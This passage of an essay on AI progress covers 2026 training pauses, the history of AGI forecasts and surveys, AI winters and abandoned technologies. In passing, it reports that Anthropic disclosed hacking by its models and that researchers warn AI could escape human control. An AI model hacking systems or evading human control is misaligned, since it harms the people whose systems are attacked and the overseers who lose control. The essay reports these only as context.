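Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days, while Amodei recommends a wait at least four times as long when everyone has to observe it. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. If so, the difference is a good measure of how much competition limits a company acting alone.

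OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported both OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions. The two main competitors in an industry rarely ask for limits on their own product, though rules that apply to both would also protect each company's position against the other.

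Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, have warned that AI could soon escape human control. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence by joining the race, and that the safety standards it hopes they will copy are far too low. He thinks a company that delays one model by six weeks is still mostly racing.

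### Wooldridge's disaster

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, has described the kind of event that could drive away many funders at once. In an interview with the Guardian in February 2026, he compared AI with airships, which lost the public's confidence after the Hindenburg burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people. He thought commercial pressure was pushing companies to release AI tools before testing them properly. His examples of possible failures included a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-powered attack that grounded airlines around the world, and the collapse of a large company after an AI system did something stupid.

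The comparison fits the shared-shock problem well, because the public would probably not distinguish between one company's models and another's. But airships already had a competitor in the airplane. Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939, so travelers lost little when airships disappeared. For many uses of AI, the only replacement is the people who used to do the work.

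Nuclear power may be a closer precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Italy closed its reactors while France kept building them. A disaster could end public support for AI in one country and have much less effect in another, particularly if the second saw a chance to take the lead.

The incidents of 2026 are only a mild test of Wooldridge's scenario. Investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares four months after the company disclosed hacking by its models, so they can evidently tolerate incidents that do little damage. Amodei pointed out that the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody. Investors and governments might react very differently to an incident that killed hundreds of people.

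### Pauses and winters

The 2026 halts were unlike the AI winters, which lasted for years and drove money and people out of the field. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular kinds of work for days or weeks and kept their staff. Anthropic's share price recovered around the time it announced its delay. Many things affect share prices, but investors do not seem to have taken the delay as a sign that the technology was failing.

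Lighthill and DARPA's Jack Schwartz thought AI could do too little to justify its funding, whereas OpenAI paused because its models could do things that it could not reliably prevent.

A much longer pause could still lead to a winter. Anthropic has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, and a halt of several years would leave it paying for chips it could not use to train better models. If its investors stopped funding it during the halt, the company might be unable to resume even after solving the safety problem.

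Unlike the funders who cancelled earlier programs, the companies held back working systems in 2026, when rivals were only a few months behind. This counts against the view that competition forces every company to go as fast as it can. Amodei's January statement also looks too strong, since his own company chose to slow down ten months later.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that anyone could prevent AGI. No government ordered them, and each company decided for itself when to start again. Both companies described the pauses as a way to continue safely. A harder test would be a pause imposed on an unwilling company, or one long enough for a company to lose its lead. Neither had happened by early December 2026.

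## "Twenty years away": the record of the forecasts

Amodei wants a slowdown because he thinks far more capable systems are close. A common argument against such near-term forecasts is that AGI has been twenty years away for as long as the field has existed, so today's dates deserve no more trust than the old ones did. This argument depends on what people predicted, which anyone can check, and on what their mistakes imply about current forecasts.

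### The founders' dates

Many of the embarrassing quotations come from Herbert Simon. In a 1957 talk, which he published with Allen Newell, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. As the blog Conversable Economist (2020) points out, IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty years later, and on vastly more powerful hardware. In 1960 Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any job in an organization in "much less than 25 years" and, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, that computers would match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade.

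Simon's best-known sentence, that machines would be able within twenty years to do "any work that a man can do", is usually dated to 1965, when he published *The shape of automation for men and management*. But Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old forecasts to their sources for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Histories that list failed predictions by Simon from both 1960 and 1965 are therefore probably counting much the same prediction twice.

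Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant general intelligence, because the same passage says people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defense is weak because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. If a machine does one job a hundred times as well as a person and another twice as well, the person has a comparative advantage in the second. Simon's prediction about which jobs people would still hold is therefore consistent with his expectation that machines would be capable of all the work by about 1980.

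Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Critics more often quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which he supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. That quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence, because Minsky denied saying it and the article contains clear errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely navigate a straight corridor, could travel around the moon for months.

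The statistician I. J. Good fits the complaint best, because he kept revising his date. He described the machine a little differently each time.

| Year of forecast | Good's date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | about 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1970 | about 1994 | 24 |

In eleven years his date moved back by fifteen.

Other well-informed people did not share this optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the committee that reviewed machine translation, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated neurons for a decade or two. Muehlhauser thinks an analyst who had studied the field for more than 40 hours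 would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits hindsight makes this hard to judge.

### The 1972 poll

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50.

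*Michie Survey*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, instead says that almost all of them expected to wait more than 20 years. The two summaries probably count the "20 years" answers differently, since that answer could mean "by then" or "not before then". Little is known about how the poll was run, and Michie wrote that such forecasts lacked an objective basis.

On Muehlhauser's reading, 59 percent of the respondents were wrong, because AGI had not arrived by 2022. MIRI says the group did fairly well, since the most common answer was "More than 50 years". Either way, a decade after Simon's prediction, only about a quarter of the specialists agreed with anything like it.

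### What the collections contain

The main statistical support for "always twenty years away" comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, 34 (36 percent) put it 16 to 25 years after the forecast.

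If the predictions had been spread evenly over the following fifty years, a ten-year band would have held 20 percent of them. The forecasts did cluster around twenty years, but almost two-thirds lay outside that cluster, and gaps of fifty years between forecasters were common. The method may also have enlarged the cluster. To compare forecasts, Armstrong reduced each to one year and used the midpoint when someone gave a range, so he counted "ten to thirty years" as twenty.

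Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The pattern did not hold, since the predicted date was within five years of the forecaster's expected death in only 12 of 55 cases.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Both men acknowledged the error, and Armstrong recalculated the shares by type of forecaster, using an edited version of the data and a wider band.

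| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Predictions of AI in about twenty years therefore came mainly from futurists and people already trying to build AGI. Each group is small, but the difference is large.

Muehlhauser explains that the collections contain so many of these people because the people who searched for forecasts belonged to the same circles as many of those they found. Of the 65 forecasts he sorted, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who met through the mailing lists of the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one blogger, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts date from 1971 to 1992, so the collection gives almost no evidence that anyone expected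 AGI soon during the expert-systems boom. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs.

Publication adds another bias, because people rarely write books about exciting things they expect to be a long way off. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, reports that a cursory comparison found the dates predicted in surveys to be 0 to 23 years later than those in public statements by similar people.

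The skeptics still have a good point that the predicted date kept receding, even if it was not always twenty years away. Open Philanthropy (2016) judged by eye from a chart that the median forecast had moved back by about one year for every year that passed, while staying 10 to 50 years ahead.

### Fixed dates and receding ones

The year a forecast names is a better test of it than how far away that year is. Suppose that in 2010 two people predicted AGI in 2030, and in 2020 one still predicted 2030 while the other predicted 2040. Both had first said AGI was twenty years away, but only the second was still saying so ten years later.

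Some futurists who made forecasts in the lean years have not changed their dates. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation. Since at least 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of AGI by about 2028. Both forecasts could still be wrong, but it will soon be possible to check them.

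AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Year for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

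If the forecast date had kept moving back at the old rate, the 2023 answer would have been 2068. Instead it was 2047, and most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. But the researchers' answers were inconsistent. When the 2023 survey asked nearly the same question, when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116.

The 2016 survey also asked experts about smaller milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in robotics and playing games. He thought the experts had been somewhat accurate about which areas would advance fastest.

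The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI required a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, or 2047 among a group of forecasters with strong track records. The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5), so it reaches 50 percent somewhat later. The institute warned that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

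The two surveys asked different people about different definitions, so their dates cannot show that the forecast moved later, even though 2050 is 24 years after 2026 and the 2023 survey also gave 24 years.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, gives much earlier dates. In March 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported that the site's estimate for AGI had fallen from about fifty years away to five within four years, which implied a date of around 2030. By July 2026 the forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, while a less demanding question about "weakly general AI" stood at August 2028. The main forecast had therefore become about two years later in sixteen months, even though models were improving quickly. Robotics may be part of the reason, since that question requires a system that can assemble a model car as well as answer questions.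 The date has come much nearer over the longer period, but its recent delay resembles the old pattern of forecasts that recede as time passes.

### Forecasts of a new winter

Critics of AI have made predictions too. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, in Armstrong's summary, that AI had nearly reached its limits. Muehlhauser expected the argument to be poor but found it largely right about the methods of the 1960s. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with hand-written symbolic rules. Several recent critics have been similarly careless about what other methods might do.

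In May 2018 the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in a blog post, *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*, that deep learning was using enormously more compute for modest gains and that self-driving cars were in trouble. Scaling laws later confirmed the first claim, and self-driving cars arrived years late. But OpenAI released its first GPT model a month after his post, and investors were willing to pay for small reductions in error because useful abilities came with them.

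Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of deep learning, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that making networks larger would not make them reliable and that the field needed to combine them with symbolic methods. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March. His case was stronger in late 2024, when the results of pretraining disappointed, but models' abilities kept rising. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since even the best models still make confident mistakes.

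In March 2023 William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that another AI winter was coming. He said that Moore's law seemed to be over, that few valuable jobs could tolerate answers that were right only 99 percent of the time, and that a ChatGPT query cost perhaps three to five times as much as a Google search. The costs mattered less than he expected because the price of a given ability fell quickly. He also underestimated how many jobs can tolerate errors. Programmers, for example, can check code by running it, and programming became the industry's largest market. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was earning more in a day than it had in all of 2023.

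Disappointment spread again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 after a long build-up. The *New Yorker* published an article by Cal Newport titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Six months later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks about four times as long as those GPT-5 could complete.

None of the predicted winters has come so far, if a winter means that yearly investment falls by half. That test is crude, since corporate investment in AI reportedly fell by 49 percent between 2014 and 2015, and 2015 is not remembered as a winter. Piekniewski also compared the winter he predicted to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come but impossible to date. Such a prediction cannot be proven wrong, and Drago made the same objection to the Mechanize essay. Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989, by contrast, was specific enough to check.

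### What a poor record justifies

The failed dates are a good reason to give little weight to anyone's unexplained guess. They are not evidence that AGI is far away. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance of AGI within twenty years, and that forecasters say "twenty years" 40 percent of the time whether or not it is true. After hearing one say it, the listener's estimate should be:

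(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 30 percent

A forecast that AGI is "twenty years away" gives no information about whether AGI is near, so it should not change the estimated probability that it is. That probability should fall only if forecasters are less likely to say "twenty years" when AGI is near than when it is far off, and nobody has shown that. Estimating it requires other evidence, such as how fast models are improving or whether funding will last.

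There are also good reasons to expect these forecasts to be poor. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts do best when they soon learn whether they were right, and that people who forecast AGI get almost no such feedback. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that many long-range forecasts on other subjects are too vague to score, so they offer little guidance either.

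Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is progress from more work and money, from insight, which is much harder to predict. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, then 153 years old. Lindy's law would have implied an 8 percent chance (14/167) of it being solved within 14 years, but according to Mowshowitz it was. A cautious forecast would therefore probably have been too late, whereas Simon's chess prediction was thirty years too early.

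Armstrong and Sotala advised dramatically increasing the uncertainty in every date. John McCarthy had already given a wide range in 1972, when he thought human-level AI might take five years or five hundred because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. His range was too wide to plan a budget around, but unlike Simon's and Good's dates, it has not yet proved wrong.

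## Delay or derailment: two readings of the winters

McCarthy's range was so wide because he thought human-level AI required discoveries that nobody had made. If he was right, the AI winters may have done lasting harm by driving away people who might have made those discoveries. If AI mainly needed faster computers, the winters hardly mattered, because engineers kept improving computers regardless of AI funding.

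On the delay reading, the winters only postponed progress that was coming anyway. On the derailment reading, they ended some lines of work for good, and which ones survived depended on choices and luck.

### The case for delay

After each cut, someone eventually resumed work on the same problems, though the sponsors and names changed. Siemens revived the Texas translation project in 1978. Britain was funding AI again about ten years after the Lighthill report, and neural networks returned to favor after two slumps.

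The price of computing power would explain why the interruptions did so little harm. Barnett and colleagues estimate that there was first enough compute to train GPT-4 around 2020, and OpenAI trained it only two years later. If the winters had set AI back by decades, developers in 2020 should have had far more compute than they knew how to use.

The same argument works for AlexNet, which took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. The table shows how long that would have taken on earlier machines, based on their rough speeds and assuming full use of each machine.

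| Year | Machine | Operations per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A good workstation | 10 million | 1,600 years |
| 2000 | A desktop computer | 1 billion | 16 years |
| 2012 | Two graphics cards | 1 trillion | 6 days |

A professor with a perfect design for AlexNet in 1990 could not have tested it. On this view, the researchers who gave up on neural networks in the 1990s lost little, because nobody could have demonstrated the method's strength until affordable computers were about 100,000 times faster than a good 1990 workstation.

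The roboticist Hans Moravec made a general version of this argument in the middle of the slump. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He estimated that the brain performs about 100 trillion operations per second and predicted that cheap computers would reach that speed in the 2020s. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Nvidia started selling a $1,600 graphics card that could do about 80 trillion. The two figures measure somewhat different operations, and nobody knows whether his estimate for the brain was right. But few forecasts from the 1990s have held up so well, and he based this one on trends in computing rather than on how AI research was faring.

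Moravec also supplied the main evidence against the argument. In Chapter 3 of his 1998 book, he noted that advanced AI systems had been stuck for several decades at about a million instructions per second, even though computers had become far more powerful. He gave two reasons in a reply to critics, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. AI never had enough money for a supercomputer, and McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need one. His figure of "a few millions" for AI's funding over the decades is far too low if it includes Strategic Computing. The second reason is more important. It means that some researchers lacked compute partly because they didn't think they needed it.

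In 1997 the US government was running ASCI Red, a supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons that cost about $50 million and did a trillion operations per second. In theory it could have trained AlexNet in about six days, as fast as Krizhevsky's graphics cards did fifteen years later. The experiment would have failed, though, because nobody had 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1997. Still, compute only determined when researchers with little money could afford the work, and a sponsor with more faith in neural networks could have paid for it earlier.

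### The case for derailment

When money returned to AI after 2012, companies spent it on neural networks, which computer scientists had "purged from the mainstream" of their field, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Companies did not revive the Lisp machine or Japan's parallel inference machine of the 1980s. The field still aimed to build intelligent machines after the winter, but its main method had changed.

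Defenders of the delay reading can reply that Lisp machines disappeared because ordinary computers became better at the same job, and that losing a product isn't a derailment if people can still do what it did. Many of the Lisp machines' useful features survived in software. Python and JavaScript, for example, have automatic garbage collection and check types while the program runs, two things that Symbolics built special hardware to speed up.

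The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) makes an argument that is harder for the delay reading to answer. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit the existing tools can look like a failure, so researchers abandon it.

Neural networks show how this can happen. Passing 1,000 numbers through a layer with 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications, and none depends on another's result, so they can all be done at once. An ordinary processor of the 1980s did them one after another. A Lisp machine was no better, because its special circuits were for following lists and checking data types. Japan's machines had hundreds of processors but were designed to apply logical rules. Graphics chips do thousands of multiplications at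 once because video games need the same kind of arithmetic to draw a screen. In 2012 Google researchers trained a network with about a billion weights on 1,000 ordinary machines. A year later, a Stanford group trained one of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

Nobody designed graphics chips for AI, so they were good luck for neural networks. In *Paths Untaken*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022) suggests that the hardware lottery may have delayed neural networks by decades because it drew early attention and money to symbolic AI. If so, the derailment began during the boom, when DARPA and MITI paid for machines that only symbolic AI could use well, and the winter of the late 1980s partly corrected it.

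The blog post *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) disagrees with Hooker. It argues that successful methods apply basic principles of intelligence, shared by brains and machines, to whatever hardware is available. Almost all machine-learning research before 2012 used ordinary processors, and almost all of it now uses graphics chips. Researchers therefore switched to hardware that suited the method, which is good evidence against the idea that existing hardware alone determines which methods succeed. But they could switch only because a suitable chip was already on sale, and other methods might have needed a chip that nobody made.

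The same problem may be affecting research now. Hooker warns that specialized chips make it increasingly expensive to try unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as a possible example. A transformer usually writes one token at a time, while a text diffusion model starts with a rough or blank passage and improves many words at once. If chip makers optimize chips for transformers, text diffusion may seem worse than it is. This matters for the near-term claim only if transformers fall short, because the industry would then have to change its hardware as well as its ideas.

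Hardware can favor some ideas, but researchers can also speed up the development of new hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make them.

### The later of two dates

A toy model shows when a winter would matter. Suppose that an AI system needs suitable hardware, which is ready in year H, and the right ideas, which are ready in year I. The system arrives in whichever year is later:

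arrival = max(H, I)

If a winter delays the ideas by d years, it costs:

max(H, I + d) − max(H, I) years

The table assumes that the hardware is ready in 2020 and that the winter delays the ideas by ten years.

| Ideas ready without the winter | Ideas ready with the winter | Arrival without the winter | Arrival with the winter | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 0 |
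| 2012 | 2022 | 2020 | 2022 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2028 | 2020 | 2028 | 8 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

The same winter can delay AI by a decade or not at all, depending on whether the ideas or the hardware would otherwise have been ready first. If the ideas would have been ready first, by more years than the winter lasts, the winter causes no delay. If the hardware would have been ready first, each year of winter delays progress by a year.

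The dates suggest that the slump of the 1990s did little to delay AlexNet. Its main idea, backpropagation, was well known by 1986, 26 years before cheap graphics chips became fast enough in about 2012. The gap was much shorter for language models. Google published the transformer in 2017, only three years before Barnett and colleagues' date for GPT-4's hardware. A ten-year winter that delayed the transformer to 2027 would have delayed GPT-4 by about seven years, assuming that the hardware still arrived in 2020.

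That last assumption is doubtful. Sales of video games and personal computers paid for better chips in the 1990s, so an AI winter did not delay hardware. By 2020, much of Nvidia's growth came from deep learning, and AI companies now buy most of the world's most advanced chips. A new AI winter would therefore delay hardware as well as ideas.

Suppose that the next major system needs ideas that were ready in 2022 and hardware that will be ready in 2030. A winter that delays only the ideas by ten years moves the system's arrival from 2030 to 2032. A winter that delays both by ten years moves it to 2040. Having the ideas early reduces the delay only if hardware keeps improving during the winter, so even someone who is sure that past winters were harmless should expect a new one to cause a longer delay.

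The model also assumes that there is only one route to the goal. If there are two, the faster one determines the arrival date. Suppose neural networks reach the goal in 2020, after researchers have abandoned logic programming. Abandoning it caused a five-year delay if it would have succeeded in 2015, but no delay if it would have taken until 2050. Nobody can tell which is true, because nobody knows when an abandoned route would have succeeded. Cyc is some evidence for the later date, since its builders never stopped working on it and still didn't reach their goal, but it was one project with one design.

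To prevent AGI altogether, a winter would have to close every route to it. Losing a company or a type of computer would not be enough. The published papers would have to be forgotten or useless, or everyone able to continue the work would have to stop trying. No AI winter has come close to either.

### How much one or two cases can show

"AI always comes back" is a weak argument when it has come back so few times. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the supposed winter of the 1970s owes more to online summaries than to scholarly history. If he is right, there has been only one real winter and one recovery. The mathematician Laplace proposed a simple rule for such cases. After n successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of another success is:

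(n + 1) / (n + 2)

That gives a probability of two in three for another recovery after one, and three in four after two. The rule assumes that every attempt is alike and that the observer knew nothing beforehand, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show that one or two recoveries without a failure fall well short of guaranteeing another.

The cases are not a fair sample either. People study the history of AI because AI is important now, and it would be much less important if the work had never revived. By contrast, few people describe the decline of airships as a "winter". If ten technologies lose their funding, four recover, and historians write about winters only in those four, every winter they describe will end in recovery, even though only 40 percent of the technologies recovered.

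Maas describes a related distortion. Dangerous weapons that governments built are easy to remember, while the ones they cancelled get little attention. Historians then tend to assume that a cancelled technology would never have worked. That assumption favors the delay reading, because it implies that nothing valuable was lost when a line of work was abandoned.

The word "winter" adds to the problem because it suggests a season that ends. As Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Drew McDermott borrowed the term from the scientific debate over nuclear winter, the possibility that soot from burning cities could block out the sun and cool the planet. The people who first feared an AI winter were imagining a disaster, and the comparison did not imply a recovery.

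Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, argues in her article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, so there is no single thing that could have a winter. It covers programs for predicting protein shapes, playing chess, transcribing speech and recommending products. She thinks "AI winter" describes events from the viewpoint of the field's promoters. When the overall goal was out of fashion, researchers kept working on practical problems such as translation and speech, often without calling the work AI.

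If Bender is right, the claim that "AI resumed" means less than it seems to. DARPA cut funding for expert systems and self-driving vehicles in the 1980s, and investors in the 2010s paid for neural networks that recognized photographs. The investors were funding different work from what DARPA had stopped, though both efforts were called AI and the name helped both raise money.

Bender goes too far when she says that AI systems are all separate and built for one purpose. That was true of most AI for decades, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and answer questions about a photograph. Her own account of the field's origins also gives the delay reading some support. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting included neural networks and machines that improve themselves, so the method that eventually succeeded was part of the program from the start. Her argument about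 the history is stronger. Anyone who counts recoveries has to say what recovered, and it was more an aim and a brand than a body of work.

### Technologies abandoned outside AI

A wider set of cases would help, and several people have collected them. Maas has listed about 160 candidates for technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, though many still need investigation. *Paths Untaken* describes some long delays with surprisingly small causes. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. In England, investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

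Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) adds the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. At that rate, more than three million died during the eleven-year gap, though penicillin could have saved only some of them. The case counts against Barnett and colleagues' claim that invention quickly follows once the prerequisites exist. It is still an example of delay, because Howard Florey's team at Oxford eventually developed the drug.

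Nuclear weapons are Barnett and colleagues' main example of a technology that nobody could refuse. Maas counts between 31 and 38 national programs that were started or considered, and says most ended without a bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so roughly three-quarters of the governments on his list gave up. Many of those governments, however, were American allies and could rely on American weapons instead. This is evidence that states can refuse to build a powerful weapon of their own, but not that the world can do without one, because it takes only one country to keep the technology in existence.

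Human cloning comes closer to a worldwide refusal. Grace points out that almost no country pursues it, even without much explicit coordination. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a declaration against all human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration isn't binding, and many of the states that opposed it wanted to allow research on cloned embryos but not reproductive cloning. Still, cloning is on hold rather than derailed, because biologists have kept the knowledge and a government that changed its mind could begin within a few years.

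Apollo stopped after it had succeeded. Drago uses the program as an example of a government developing technology outside normal economic incentives, because the United States saw its contest with the Soviet Union as a matter of survival. Astronauts last landed on the Moon in December 1972. Morrison (2025), a novelist who opposes the idea of unstoppable AI, notes that NASA no longer has the tools and manufacturing methods that produced the engines of its Saturn V rocket. The drawings and the physics survived, but the factories and the skilled workforce did not. The United States had funded the program because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and the funding declined once it had won.

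Nuclear power shows how pausing a technology can make it look unpromising later. New technologies usually become cheaper as people build more of them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970. Then public opposition and regulation reduced construction, so builders stopped learning how to make plants cheaply and safely. Nuclear power is now too expensive in many places, and someone who looks only at today's prices might conclude that it never had a future. AI Impacts is unsure whether limits on the use of AI would slow its development in the same way, since a company can train a stronger model without selling it to anyone.

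People objected to nuclear power and cloning because of the harm they might do, whereas in the AI winters, sponsors were disappointed by how little AI could do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of harms that would fall on other people. The related page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts AI winters on a separate list of cases where people seem to have missed an opportunity for other reasons, and notes that nobody at the project has investigated them.

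| Case | Did the technology work? | Main reason the work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Poorly | Sponsors thought it wasn't worth the cost |
| DARPA's land vehicle, 1987 | Not well enough | Disappointment and a smaller budget |
| Moon landings, 1972 | Yes | The United States had won the race and wanted to save money |
| Nuclear power in Italy after 1986 | Yes | Public fear after Chernobyl |
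| Human cloning | In other mammals | Ethical and safety objections |

Some critics of inevitability group all these cases together. Morrison, for example, lists the AI winters with cloning, Concorde and Apollo as proof that people can give up a technology they have already developed. His examples show that progress can stop, but not all of them show that people can choose to stop it. He also dates the second winter to 1998–2005, about ten years too late.

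One case on Maas's list, DARPA's decision to end Strategic Computing, has the same weakness. He acknowledges that sponsors abandoned some of his cases because they expected the technology to fail or cost too much. He also names three conditions that seem to have made it easier for a country or agency to stop on its own: the work took a long time and earned nothing along the way, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it.

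AI in the early 1970s met the first condition and, in Britain, came close to meeting the second. Neither holds today, because AI companies sell unfinished versions of the technology to millions of customers and no single institution controls the technology. Of the three conditions, only public dislike could still develop quickly.
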